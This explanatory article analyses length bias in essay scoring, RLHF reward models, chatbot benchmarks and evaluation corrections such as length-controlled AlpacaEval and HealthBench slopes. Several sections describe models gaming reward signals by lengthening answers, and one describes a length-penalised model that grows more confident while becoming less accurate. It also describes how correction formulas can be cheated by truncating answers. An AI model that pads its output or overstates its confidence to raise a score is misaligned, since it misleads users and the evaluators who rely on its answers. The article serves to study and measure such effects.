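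Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more likely to be right, because hard questions need more steps and models answer more of those questions wrongly. All the models in the study wrote their longest explanations for the maths problems. For example, a model might answer an easy question correctly 90% of the time with 50 words of reasoning and 95% with 100, and a hard question 50% of the time with 300 words and 60% with 600. Longer reasoning goes with better answers to each question, but when the two questions are pooled, the 300- and 600-word attempts are wrong more often than the 50- and 100-word ones.

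Comparing several attempts at the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but it can't show that length makes answers better or worse. One attempt may be long because the model checked its work, and another because it made an early mistake and used 300 words trying to recover. Randomly assigning limits on the length of the reasoning would be a better test, since the model's progress on a question could not affect the limit.

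Even when long reasoning leads to a correct answer, it may not fully record what produced that answer. Dhaini and colleagues treat explanations as a view of a model's reasoning that may be only partial or weak. Checking that each written step follows from the last doesn't show a reader what the model left out.

### Telling the three explanations apart

A researcher could test what people learned from the three explanations of summer by asking whether a planet with a tilted axis and a perfectly circular orbit would have seasons. People who understood either correct explanation should say yes, but those who believed the wrong one should say no, because the planet's distance from its sun never changes.

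The table compares this question with other measures. The entries for satisfaction and learning are predictions based on the studies above.

| Measure | Concise and padded | Padded and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | Different (40 and 120) | Same (120 each) |
| Distinct points per 100 words | Different (about 18 and 6) | Same (about 6 each) |
| Reading time at 240 words a minute | Different (10 and 30 seconds) | Same (30 seconds each) |
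| Check of the facts | Same | Different |
| Reader satisfaction | Probably higher for the padded one | Could favour either |
| Answer to the question about the planet | Probably similar | Different |

Unlike a word count, the number of points per 100 words exposes the padding. But the wrong explanation makes about seven distinct points, as many as the correct ones, so it scores the same as the padded version. Ranking the texts by satisfaction could even put the concise explanation last.

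The question about the planet identifies the wrong explanation, and the reading time shows that readers learn the same thing from the concise explanation in a third of the time. Someone who knew the subject could check the facts instead of using the question, but most people who ask a model why summer is warm don't know the subject well enough to do that.

The table has no measure of faithfulness because faithfulness can't be measured from the texts alone. A model might arrive at the tilt by working through the geometry or by repeating a sentence common in its training data, and could produce the same 40 words either way.

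## What happens when length is rewarded

Most of the writers in the SAT and TOEFL studies had no word count to aim for. When a grade or a training reward depends on length, writers have a reason to lengthen their texts however they can, and the correlation those studies found may no longer hold.

Knowledge and effort make a text both longer and better, while padding only makes it longer. Length *L* is the sum of the words that carry content, *S*, and the padding, *P*, but quality depends only on *S*. If the amount of padding varies between writers and has nothing to do with their ability, the correlation between length and quality falls from *r* to

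$$r' = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_P^2 / \sigma_S^2}}$$

where σ is a standard deviation. Suppose that the SAT essays contained no padding, and that students then started adding amounts that varied as much as the essays' original lengths did. The correlation of 0.62 would drop to 0.44.

If every student added exactly 100 words of padding, the correlation would stay at 0.62, because the order of the essays by length wouldn't change. But a formula fitted to the old essays would score each new one about 1.3 points too high. In a timed test, padding would also leave students less time to think of arguments, so the essays might get worse as they got longer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it.

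### Stock phrases in GRE essays

Shell language is padding made up of stock phrases that fit any essay, such as "there are many sides to this complex issue." Students can memorise it before a test. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) used a program to search more than 200,000 GRE essays for shell language, and checked its results against the judgement of two scoring experts. They then used the program to choose essays for rescoring.

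Bejar and colleagues found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. The essays received lower marks when rescored, which they attribute to leniency in the original scoring. The drop would suggest that shell language had raised the original scores only if it were larger for essays that contained more shell language.

The result is reassuring about stock phrases, but markers may recognise those more easily than other padding, such as an argument restated in new words. The comparison could also miss an effect of stock phrases if both groups of markers responded to them in the same way.

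### Grading by word count

A teacher who gives higher grades for more words, or sets a high minimum word count, teaches some students to pad. A student who has explained the causes of a war in 600 words and needs 1,000 can look for another cause or, more easily, repeat the ones already given. This habit prepares students poorly for most writing outside school, because a teacher already knows the subject and has to read to the end, while other readers want to learn something and can stop.

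Practice probably helps students most when they make many attempts and get feedback on each. Five pieces of 200 words give a student five chances to plan, write and be corrected, compared with one chance for a padded piece of 1,000 words. A teacher can also set a maximum length, which forces students to decide which points matter most. The usual argument for rewarding length is that students get more practice when they write more, and this has some force for a reluctant beginner who would otherwise write two lines.

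Counting words to track a child's progress, as in curriculum-based measurement, is safer as long as the count doesn't affect the child's grade. A pupil who knows the total matters can raise it by writing "very" three times.

### How a preference becomes a reward

Developers can reward a language model for length without intending to. The usual route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps:

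1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Sometimes a language model makes the choice instead.
2. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number as its score.
3. The model that writes the answers produces new ones, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

In the second step, the reward model learns scores *R* that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula

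$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The third step usually includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Length can start to influence training at the first step if the preferred answers tend to be longer, for whatever reason, even if the difference is slight. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in a well-known set of preference data from Anthropic, the preferred answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. But the reward model may give length far more weight than the data justify, because length is much easier to detect than quality. The third step then searches for the answers that score highest, and making answers longer is an easy way to raise the score.

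Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this also encourages wordiness if the preferred answers are systematically longer. One remedy is to use the average probability per token instead of the answer's total.

### How much of the gain was length

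In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured the effect on small models that are now old. They trained the models on three kinds of preference data: people's choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and pairs of model-generated answers, one meant to be helpful and the other unhelpful (RLCD).

To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. A gain within a group can't come from a large change in length. The table shows the gain within groups as a share of the total gain in reward. The win rates show how often simulated human judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

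| Data | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came with longer answers. This estimate is rough, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, the share not due to length was 15%. That share was higher on Stack, possibly because its answers were already close to a length limit before training.

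For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula based only on an answer's length, with the highest reward at a target length. It did about as well as the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour longer answers, but such a bias can't fully explain the result. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, the answers were longer than those from length-only training (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time.

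Training for length therefore changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the model had to reach the target by writing more descriptively. On two of the three datasets, removing the penalty cut the win rate to 53% or less, even though the answers got longer. If this explanation is right, a reward for length can produce extra content when padding is penalized heavily enough.

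The 2% figure shows that the reward rose mainly with length, but the longer answers may have contained more useful information.

### Excess length in recent chatbots

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, avoided this problem by asking questions for which a very short answer is enough. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts of three kinds: unclear messages such as "help," simple factual questions, and requests for one line of code. For each prompt they wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. The score is the number of extra characters in a model's answer:

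$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ \text{answer length} - \text{shortest sufficient length})$$

"Jupiter" is a sufficient answer to the question of which planet is the largest in the solar system. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave just the name, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added true but unrequested facts, such as the planet's diameter.

A model's overall score is the average of its median excess on the three kinds of prompt. Among 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, had the lowest score, at 23 characters. GPT-5.2 came ninth with 87 characters, or roughly 15 words. Its excess came mainly on unclear messages, where the median was 190 characters, compared with 21 on coding requests.

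Borisov and colleagues report that excess length rises slightly with release date, with a correlation of 0.21 across 57 models. Release date therefore explains only 4% of the variance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.45, so there may be no trend. The benchmark also doesn't show that preference training caused the excess, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least verbose model even though OpenAI trained it on human preferences too.

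Output on harder questions has grown much faster. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year for ordinary models and 5 for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Some of this growth is useful. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 593 tokens on competition maths problems and solved 8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1,436 and solved 22%.

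### When reward models overcorrect

Developers now try to remove the preference for length from reward models, and sometimes overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words), and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

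None of the five did. The oldest favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones marked them down, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

A reward model that penalises padding in maths may still encourage longer answers elsewhere. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained a chatbot with one of the newer reward models from this test, and the chatbot's answers on a chat benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Perhaps the reward model gave higher scores for extra detail in conversation, where there is no single correct answer to check a response against.

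### Penalties for length

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for each token from the reward. Li and colleagues explain why this can go wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with a penalty of 0.6 per 1,000 tokens. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while a wrong one of 50 tokens gets −0.03, so the model is rewarded more for the short wrong answer. A smaller penalty would fix this example, but if every attempt at a hard question is wrong, the rewards differ only by length, and training still favours the shortest attempt.

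Li and colleagues multiply instead:

$$\text{new reward} = \text{reward} \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.33 \times \dfrac{\text{length}}{\text{average length}}}$$

The average covers several attempts at the same question, so the reward automatically allows longer answers to hard questions. In the example, the correct answer now gets about 0.61 and the wrong one gets 0, no matter how short it is. With this reward, the chatbot's answers averaged 1,178 tokens and its benchmark score was slightly higher than with ordinary training (92.8 versus 90.6).

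Multiplication still leaves some incentive to be too brief. If the only two attempts are a good answer of 2,000 tokens worth 0.7 and a mediocre one of 100 tokens worth 0.5, their new rewards are 0.43 and 0.48, so the mediocre answer gets the higher reward.

A hard limit on length causes another problem, because an answer that exceeds it gets no reward. According to *DLER* (2025), the model then learns mostly from easy questions that it can already answer briefly. In one run, its answers settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000. Leaving out questions that were too easy or too hard helped it use more of the allowed length.

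Training without a length penalty also has drawbacks. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), the visible answers grew rapidly without one, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With a penalty, both grew at a moderate pace.

### Shorter but worse

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines the side effects of a subtracted length penalty on a small Llama model. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have thought the penalty harmless.

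Their explanation is that the reward model also favours confident answers. A length penalty discourages phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" because they add words, and the model is then trained towards sounding sure. This fits the rise in confidence, but the lost words may also have helped the model reach the right answer. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases like this one and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

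A correction can also fail to account for questions that need long answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, compared two existing corrections with an ordinary reward model. On "length-sensitive" data, the reward model's error rate rose from 19% to about 45% after correction. On the rest of the data, it fell from 64% to less than 40%.

These figures exaggerate the harm, because Bu and colleagues sorted the data by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by what the question asked for. Any reward model that relies less on length will do worse when the longer answer was preferred and better when it wasn't. Overall accuracy fell only from 62% to 58% or 59%.

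The effect on the writing model is stronger evidence. Its answers averaged 198 tokens before training and 261 after training with the uncorrected reward. With one correction, which balanced the lengths in the preference data, they averaged 125. These shorter answers won 25% of comparisons with the uncorrected model's and lost 45%. Bu and colleagues' own method estimates from each question how much length should count. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, and they won 37% and lost 28%.

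An instruction about length can cause similar problems without any training. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding assistant to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and the text between its actions to 25. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

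### Teaching the difference between content and padding

A better reward would favour only useful additions, but ordinary preference data can't show which additions are useful. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a collection of long answers for testing reward models, rejected answers are more often short. The paper argues that this isn't necessarily bias, since long answers often contain more useful information. But many of the preferred answers came from stronger models, which may have written answers that were both better and longer.

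Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, create pairs of answers that separate length from content. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. They rewrite A several times to B's length while trying to keep its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B, its first choice probably depended on length. When this happens in more than half of the rewrites, they retrain the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also make versions of A that keep its length but lose facts or detail, and train the reward model to prefer the original.

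The method depends on shortening A without losing anything that matters. Kim and colleagues use an automatic check for changes in meaning, but such a check can miss the loss of words that a reader needed. For example, an explanation of summer could compare slanting sunlight to a torch beam spread across a table. An adult who understands angles could do without the comparison, but a ten-year-old might need it.

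## Ways to correct for length, and their errors

An evaluator comparing finished texts can adjust their scores for length, but can't retrain whoever wrote them. Each method of adjustment depends on an assumption about what the extra words contain, and most errors occur when that assumption is wrong.

### What length alone would predict

The simplest step is to leave the scores unchanged and report beside them how well length alone would have predicted the results, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the formula that beat four small essay-scoring models.

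The same check works for rankings of language models. HealthBench tests models on health conversations, using a judge model to check each answer against criteria written by doctors. HealthBench Professional does the same for questions from clinicians. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives five models' average answer lengths in characters and their scores out of 100 before and after adjusting for length.

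| Model | HealthBench length | Score | Adjusted | Professional length | Score | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 3,400 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 3,308 | 51.9 | 48.1 |

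On HealthBench, the unadjusted ranking matches the ranking by length exactly, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120. On HealthBench Professional, the model with the longest answers came last, and the rank correlation between length and score is −0.3. The HealthBench ranking is therefore much more suspect than the HealthBench Professional ranking.

We can't tell from the check what caused the match, because GPT-5.1's long answers may have contained the most useful advice, just as the better legal answers in *JUDGMENTBENCH* were nearly always the longer ones.

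### Subtracting the effect of length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the correction that current practice is based on. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions, and a judge model compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. The judge and the baseline were both a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

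Developers could easily inflate a model's win rate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. Telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

Their correction has two steps. The first fits a formula to the judge's choices, with separate terms for the model, the length of its answer and the instruction:

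$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns any number *t* into a probability. The θs are the general strength of the tested model *m* and the baseline *b*, and the ℓs are the lengths of their answers. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the length differences, puts those differences on a common scale. The tanh function makes a huge difference count for little more than a large one. The number φ is the strength of the link between length and winning. The number $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction *x* for the baseline, and the ψs allow difficulty to affect each model differently.

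The second step sets the length term to zero and averages over the instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \text{average}_x\Big[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, and the tested model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, the length term is tanh(1), or about 0.76, and the model wins about 59% of the time, since logistic(−0.4 + 0.76) is about 0.59. With the length term set to zero, it wins about 40% of the time.

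Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the judge would have chosen the model's answers if they had matched the baseline's in length without otherwise changing in quality. Nobody has written or judged those answers. A model that had to cut a third of its words might lose a useful example along with the filler, and the formula doesn't account for that loss.

The correction made scores on the test much harder to inflate. The baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places in the rankings, while an open model that averaged 2,616 characters fell eight.

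The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to people's votes on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement is just short of significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.07), and Arena voters may themselves respond to surface features such as length.

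Correcting for length also creates a way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut a model's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the bad results to shortness, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient, φ, reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

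### Matching texts by length

An evaluator can avoid estimating a length effect by comparing texts of similar length. A rough version averages two win rates, one for the instructions where the tested model wrote more than the baseline and one for those where it wrote less. Dubois and colleagues found that this average was even easier to cheat, because one of the two groups may contain very few answers. Truncating the bad answers raised the win rate by 40.8 points.

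*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposed AdapAlpaca, which matches answers more closely by length. For each AlpacaEval instruction, GPT-4 writes five reference answers, one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares each answer with the reference from the same band, so a 350-word answer is compared with the reference of 200 to 400 words.

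They also argue that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. They divide an answer's quality into *desirability*, which includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and *information mass*, the amount of information in it. They measure information mass by entropy, which doesn't rise when a text merely repeats itself.

Their experiments give this some support. An answer pasted three times had the same information mass as the original, and the judge chose it less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. When Hu and colleagues asked for more detail without those faults, the answers won. The judge was therefore not simply rewarding length. But entropy doesn't measure whether information is true or useful. The wrong explanation of summer in the earlier example might have as much information mass as a good one of the same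 length.

Hu and colleagues also compared length-controlled win rates with people's votes and concluded that the correction was unreliable. The table shows how often three kinds of GPT-4 answer won.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People's votes, ordinary reference | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled | People's votes, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
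| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The correction is meant to predict the result for answers of equal length, so the last column is a fairer comparison than the first, where people voted on answers of different lengths. The length-controlled rates differ from the last column by 6, 2 and 10 points, and from the first by 24, 7 and 17.

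The third row still looks like over-correction. People chose those answers 59% of the time at matched length, but by the length-controlled rate, they are no better than the baseline. GPT-4 wrote the matched references to a set word count, and they may be worse than its ordinary answers, which may explain part of the gap.

Matching has other weaknesses. Bands 200 words wide can still pair a 390-word answer with a 210-word one. If the question is simple, a 900-word reference is likely to be padded and easy to beat. Matching also hides wordiness, since a model that writes 600 words where 100 would do is compared only with references of similar length.

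Matching reference answers by length is more useful for checking whether an improvement is more than extra length. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of a model before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training made the model's answers longer and raised its win rates by 4.7 to 8.3 points against the ordinary references. Against length-matched references, win rates rose by 3.2 to 7.0 points, so most of the improvement remained.

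### Scoring against required points

A list of required points makes the judge look for content. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, describe a careful version, published in November 2026:

1. Doctors break the expected answer into separate criteria and weight each by its clinical importance.
2. They link every medical claim to the passage in a guideline or textbook that supports it.
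3. A judge model decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it.
4. The score is the share of the available points that the answer earns, or zero if it makes a listed safety-critical error.

Repeating a point adds nothing to the score under this scheme, but both models' scores still rose with length when Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. The median length for one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rose from about 506 characters to 1,905.

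Some of the increase may be deserved, but some may be luck, since an answer that lists ten possible diagnoses will often include the right one. Giving no marks to an answer with a dangerous error discourages such guessing, but a harmless wrong suggestion loses no marks.

The list can also favour long answers by rewarding things the question didn't ask for. Many of the criteria required the model to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. The ten systems earned an average of 16.5% of the points for matching evidence to the case. A model that adds references without being asked will do better on these criteria even if its medical reasoning is no better.

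### Charging for each character

Since lists of points don't remove the link with length, both OpenAI and Zhao and colleagues also subtract a fixed amount per character:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \beta\,(\ell - L_0)$$

Here ℓ is the length of the answer, $L_0$ is the reference length at which the score doesn't change, and β is the slope, the number of points deducted for each character beyond $L_0$. Answers shorter than $L_0$ gain points. This correction is similar to AlpacaEval's but simpler, and Zhao and colleagues cite AlpacaEval's as one of the methods they modeled theirs on.

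HealthBench Professional uses a reference length of 2,000 characters and a slope of 1.47 points per 500 characters. OpenAI estimated the slope by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings. The five models in the first table keep the same order after the adjustment, although GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.7. On the original HealthBench, where the slope is 2.99, GPT-5.1 falls from first place to last.

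Zhao and colleagues calculated four slopes, one for each of their two models on each of two kinds of case. The slopes ranged from 2.1 to 4.0 points per 500 characters on a 100-point scale, and the researchers applied the average, 2.9, to all ten systems. They set the reference length for each kind of case to the median length of the systems' ordinary answers, which was 1,151 characters for short case descriptions and 1,730 for real laboratory reports. The answers were in Chinese, which needs far fewer characters than English, so the lengths and slopes are not comparable with OpenAI's.

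The ranking on laboratory reports didn't change. On the case descriptions, Kimi-K3 rose from fourth place to second, swapping with Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro. Zhao and colleagues describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis, because they estimated the slope from only two models and applied it to all ten.

The choice of reference length matters less than it seems. Raising $L_0$ by 500 characters adds the same number of points to every model, so the ranking stays the same unless scores hit an upper or lower limit. The slope is what can change a ranking. For two models A and B, the slope at which they would tie is

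$$\beta^* = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\ell_A - \ell_B}$$

where *s* is the unadjusted score. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) shows why this figure is worth reporting. KMed-31B is a medical model from the South Korean company NAVER. Without written reasoning before its answers, it had the highest unadjusted score of four models on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult cases, and came third after adjustment. About two-thirds of its improvement over the model it was trained from also disappeared (18.9 points before adjustment, 6.8 after).

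| Test | Models | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Slope used, per 500 characters | Slope for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | KMed-31B and GPT-5.6-sol | 41.9 and 38.6 | 25.3 and 41.2 | 3.92 | 0.67 |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol | 67.9 and 62.4 | 57.8 and 59.1 | 1.47 | 1.19 |

The last column uses average lengths calculated from the published scores. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5.6-sol would overtake KMed-31B even if the true slope were only a fifth of the one used. The result on HealthBench Professional is much less certain, because Claude would stay ahead if the slope were 20% lower. A slope estimated from OpenAI's models could easily be wrong by that much for another company's model, which may use its extra words differently.

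Developers can also tune their systems' answers to the correction formula. With a penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters, adding a passage of that length raises the score only if the passage earns more than 1.47 points. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a system built for HealthBench Professional whose final writing step aims for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and never exceeds 4,000. Clinicians may well prefer the shorter answers, but a length target could also lead a system to leave out a warning that the scoring criteria don't mention.

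### When the correction removes content

Suppose that a good answer to some question would make ten points. Answer A covers eight of them in 400 words, and answer B covers five in 250. An evaluator takes off 0.02 points for every word beyond 250:

$$8 - 0.02 \times (400 - 250) = 5$$

A and B now tie, and A's real lead of three points has vanished. This is over-correction.

Suppose answer C also has 400 words, but makes only B's five points and adds 150 words of padding. A judge who favours long answers gives it an 8. The same subtraction lowers the score to 5, which is correct.

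A and C have the same length and the same score, so no formula based only on lengths and scores can treat them differently. The slope is really a sum of two parts:

$$\beta = \beta_{\text{content}} + \beta_{\text{bias}}$$

Longer answers score higher partly because they say more and partly just because they are longer. An evaluator who wants to remove bias should subtract only the second part. But asking models for more detail, as OpenAI and Zhao et al. did, estimates the sum of the two. Padding existing answers without adding content, as Goldberg et al. did with peer reviews, would estimate the bias alone. If padding raised scores by 0.005 points per word, A would lose only 0.75 points and keep most of its lead.

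Length bias may be very small when answers are graded against a list of criteria. If the judge model marks each criterion correctly, padding doesn't raise the score, and a longer answer scores higher only by meeting more criteria. Subtracting for length then penalizes answers for taking up the reader's time rather than correcting the marking. Such a penalty can be reasonable, since OpenAI notes that unnecessarily long answers are less useful to patients and doctors. But the right penalty depends on how much readers mind the extra text, which an experiment with verbosity settings doesn't measure.

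### Measuring wordiness against content

Another approach keeps the quality score unchanged and measures wordiness separately. The simplest measure is the number of points per 100 words, which is 2 for A, 2 for B and 1.25 for C. Unlike the subtraction, it distinguishes A from C, provided that someone counts the points accurately rather than relying on a judge swayed by length.

It would be a poor measure of quality by itself, because A and B get the same figure although A covers three more points. Zhao and colleagues plot a similar measure, the score per 2,000 characters. On their laboratory reports, GPT-5.6-sol gets about 0.51 and the medical system OpenEvidence about 0.41, yet OpenEvidence earned 45% of the available points and GPT-5.6-sol only 31%. Evaluators should report both coverage and density.

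YapBench counts the characters an answer uses beyond the shortest sufficient answer. Borisov and colleagues point out that without this baseline, a measure of length would count necessary content along with the excess. They rewrote or removed questions when reviewers kept disagreeing about the baseline. The baseline works for questions about capital cities and one-line commands, but the shortest sufficient explanation is different for an adult than for a ten-year-old.

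Louis and Nenkova (2014), in *Verbose, Laconic or Just Right*, tried to measure wordiness without a list of points or a model answer. They call a text concise if it has the kind of content that good writers put in a text of that length, so a long article can be concise. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a 100-word extract from each of 2,100 passages of *New York Times* editorials and measure 87 features, such as sentence length, the number of noun phrases and how specific the sentences are.
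2. Fit a regression that predicts the length of the whole passage from its extract.
3. Apply the regression to the first 100 words of a new text, and subtract the text's actual length from the predicted one.

A positive wordiness score means that the text starts with the sort of detail that suits a longer piece. Two programs summarised the same news reports. The regression predicted 343 words for the first summary, which had 253, and 597 words for the second, which had 244, so their wordiness scores were 90 and 353. The second summary also covered less of the important content.

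Across 22 summarising programs, wordiness correlated at −0.47 with a measure of how much important content the summaries included, while actual length correlated at +0.64. Word count alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of wordiness. But the wordier summaries scored higher for focus and coherence, so cutting detail might have made them harder to follow.

The measure suits texts written to a fixed length, as these summaries were. It can fail badly on other texts, because the prediction depends only on the first 100 words. Adding 353 words of filler to the end of the second summary would raise its length to the predicted 597 words, so its measured wordiness would fall to zero. The predictions are also rough, with a correlation of 0.44 between predicted and actual length on new editorials.

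### What to find out first

The right correction depends on why the texts differ in length.

| Reason for the difference | Suitable method | Likely error with the wrong method |
|---|---|---|
| Some texts contain padding | Subtract a slope estimated from padded copies | Padding earns marks |
| Some texts cover more of what readers need | Score required points, with no deduction for length | Real content loses marks |
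| The writers had different word limits | Match the texts by length, or set one limit for everyone | The scores reflect the limits |
| All the extra content is relevant, but readers have little time | Set a limit or a stated charge for length | A preference for brevity passes for a correction of bias |

Several of these reasons usually apply at once, and the mix can change from one question to the next. For example, a model may pad its answers to simple questions but use the same number of extra words well on hard ones. A single slope would then be too low for the simple questions and too high for the hard ones.

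Before choosing a correction, the evaluator can have two readers go through a sample of, say, fifty pairs of answers and label each sentence that appears only in the longer one as a new relevant point, a repetition, an irrelevance or a mistake. If most of the extra sentences make new relevant points, subtracting the whole effect of length would do more harm than good. If it remains unclear why longer answers score higher, the evaluator can publish the scores with and without the adjustment, and the slope at which the leading models would tie.
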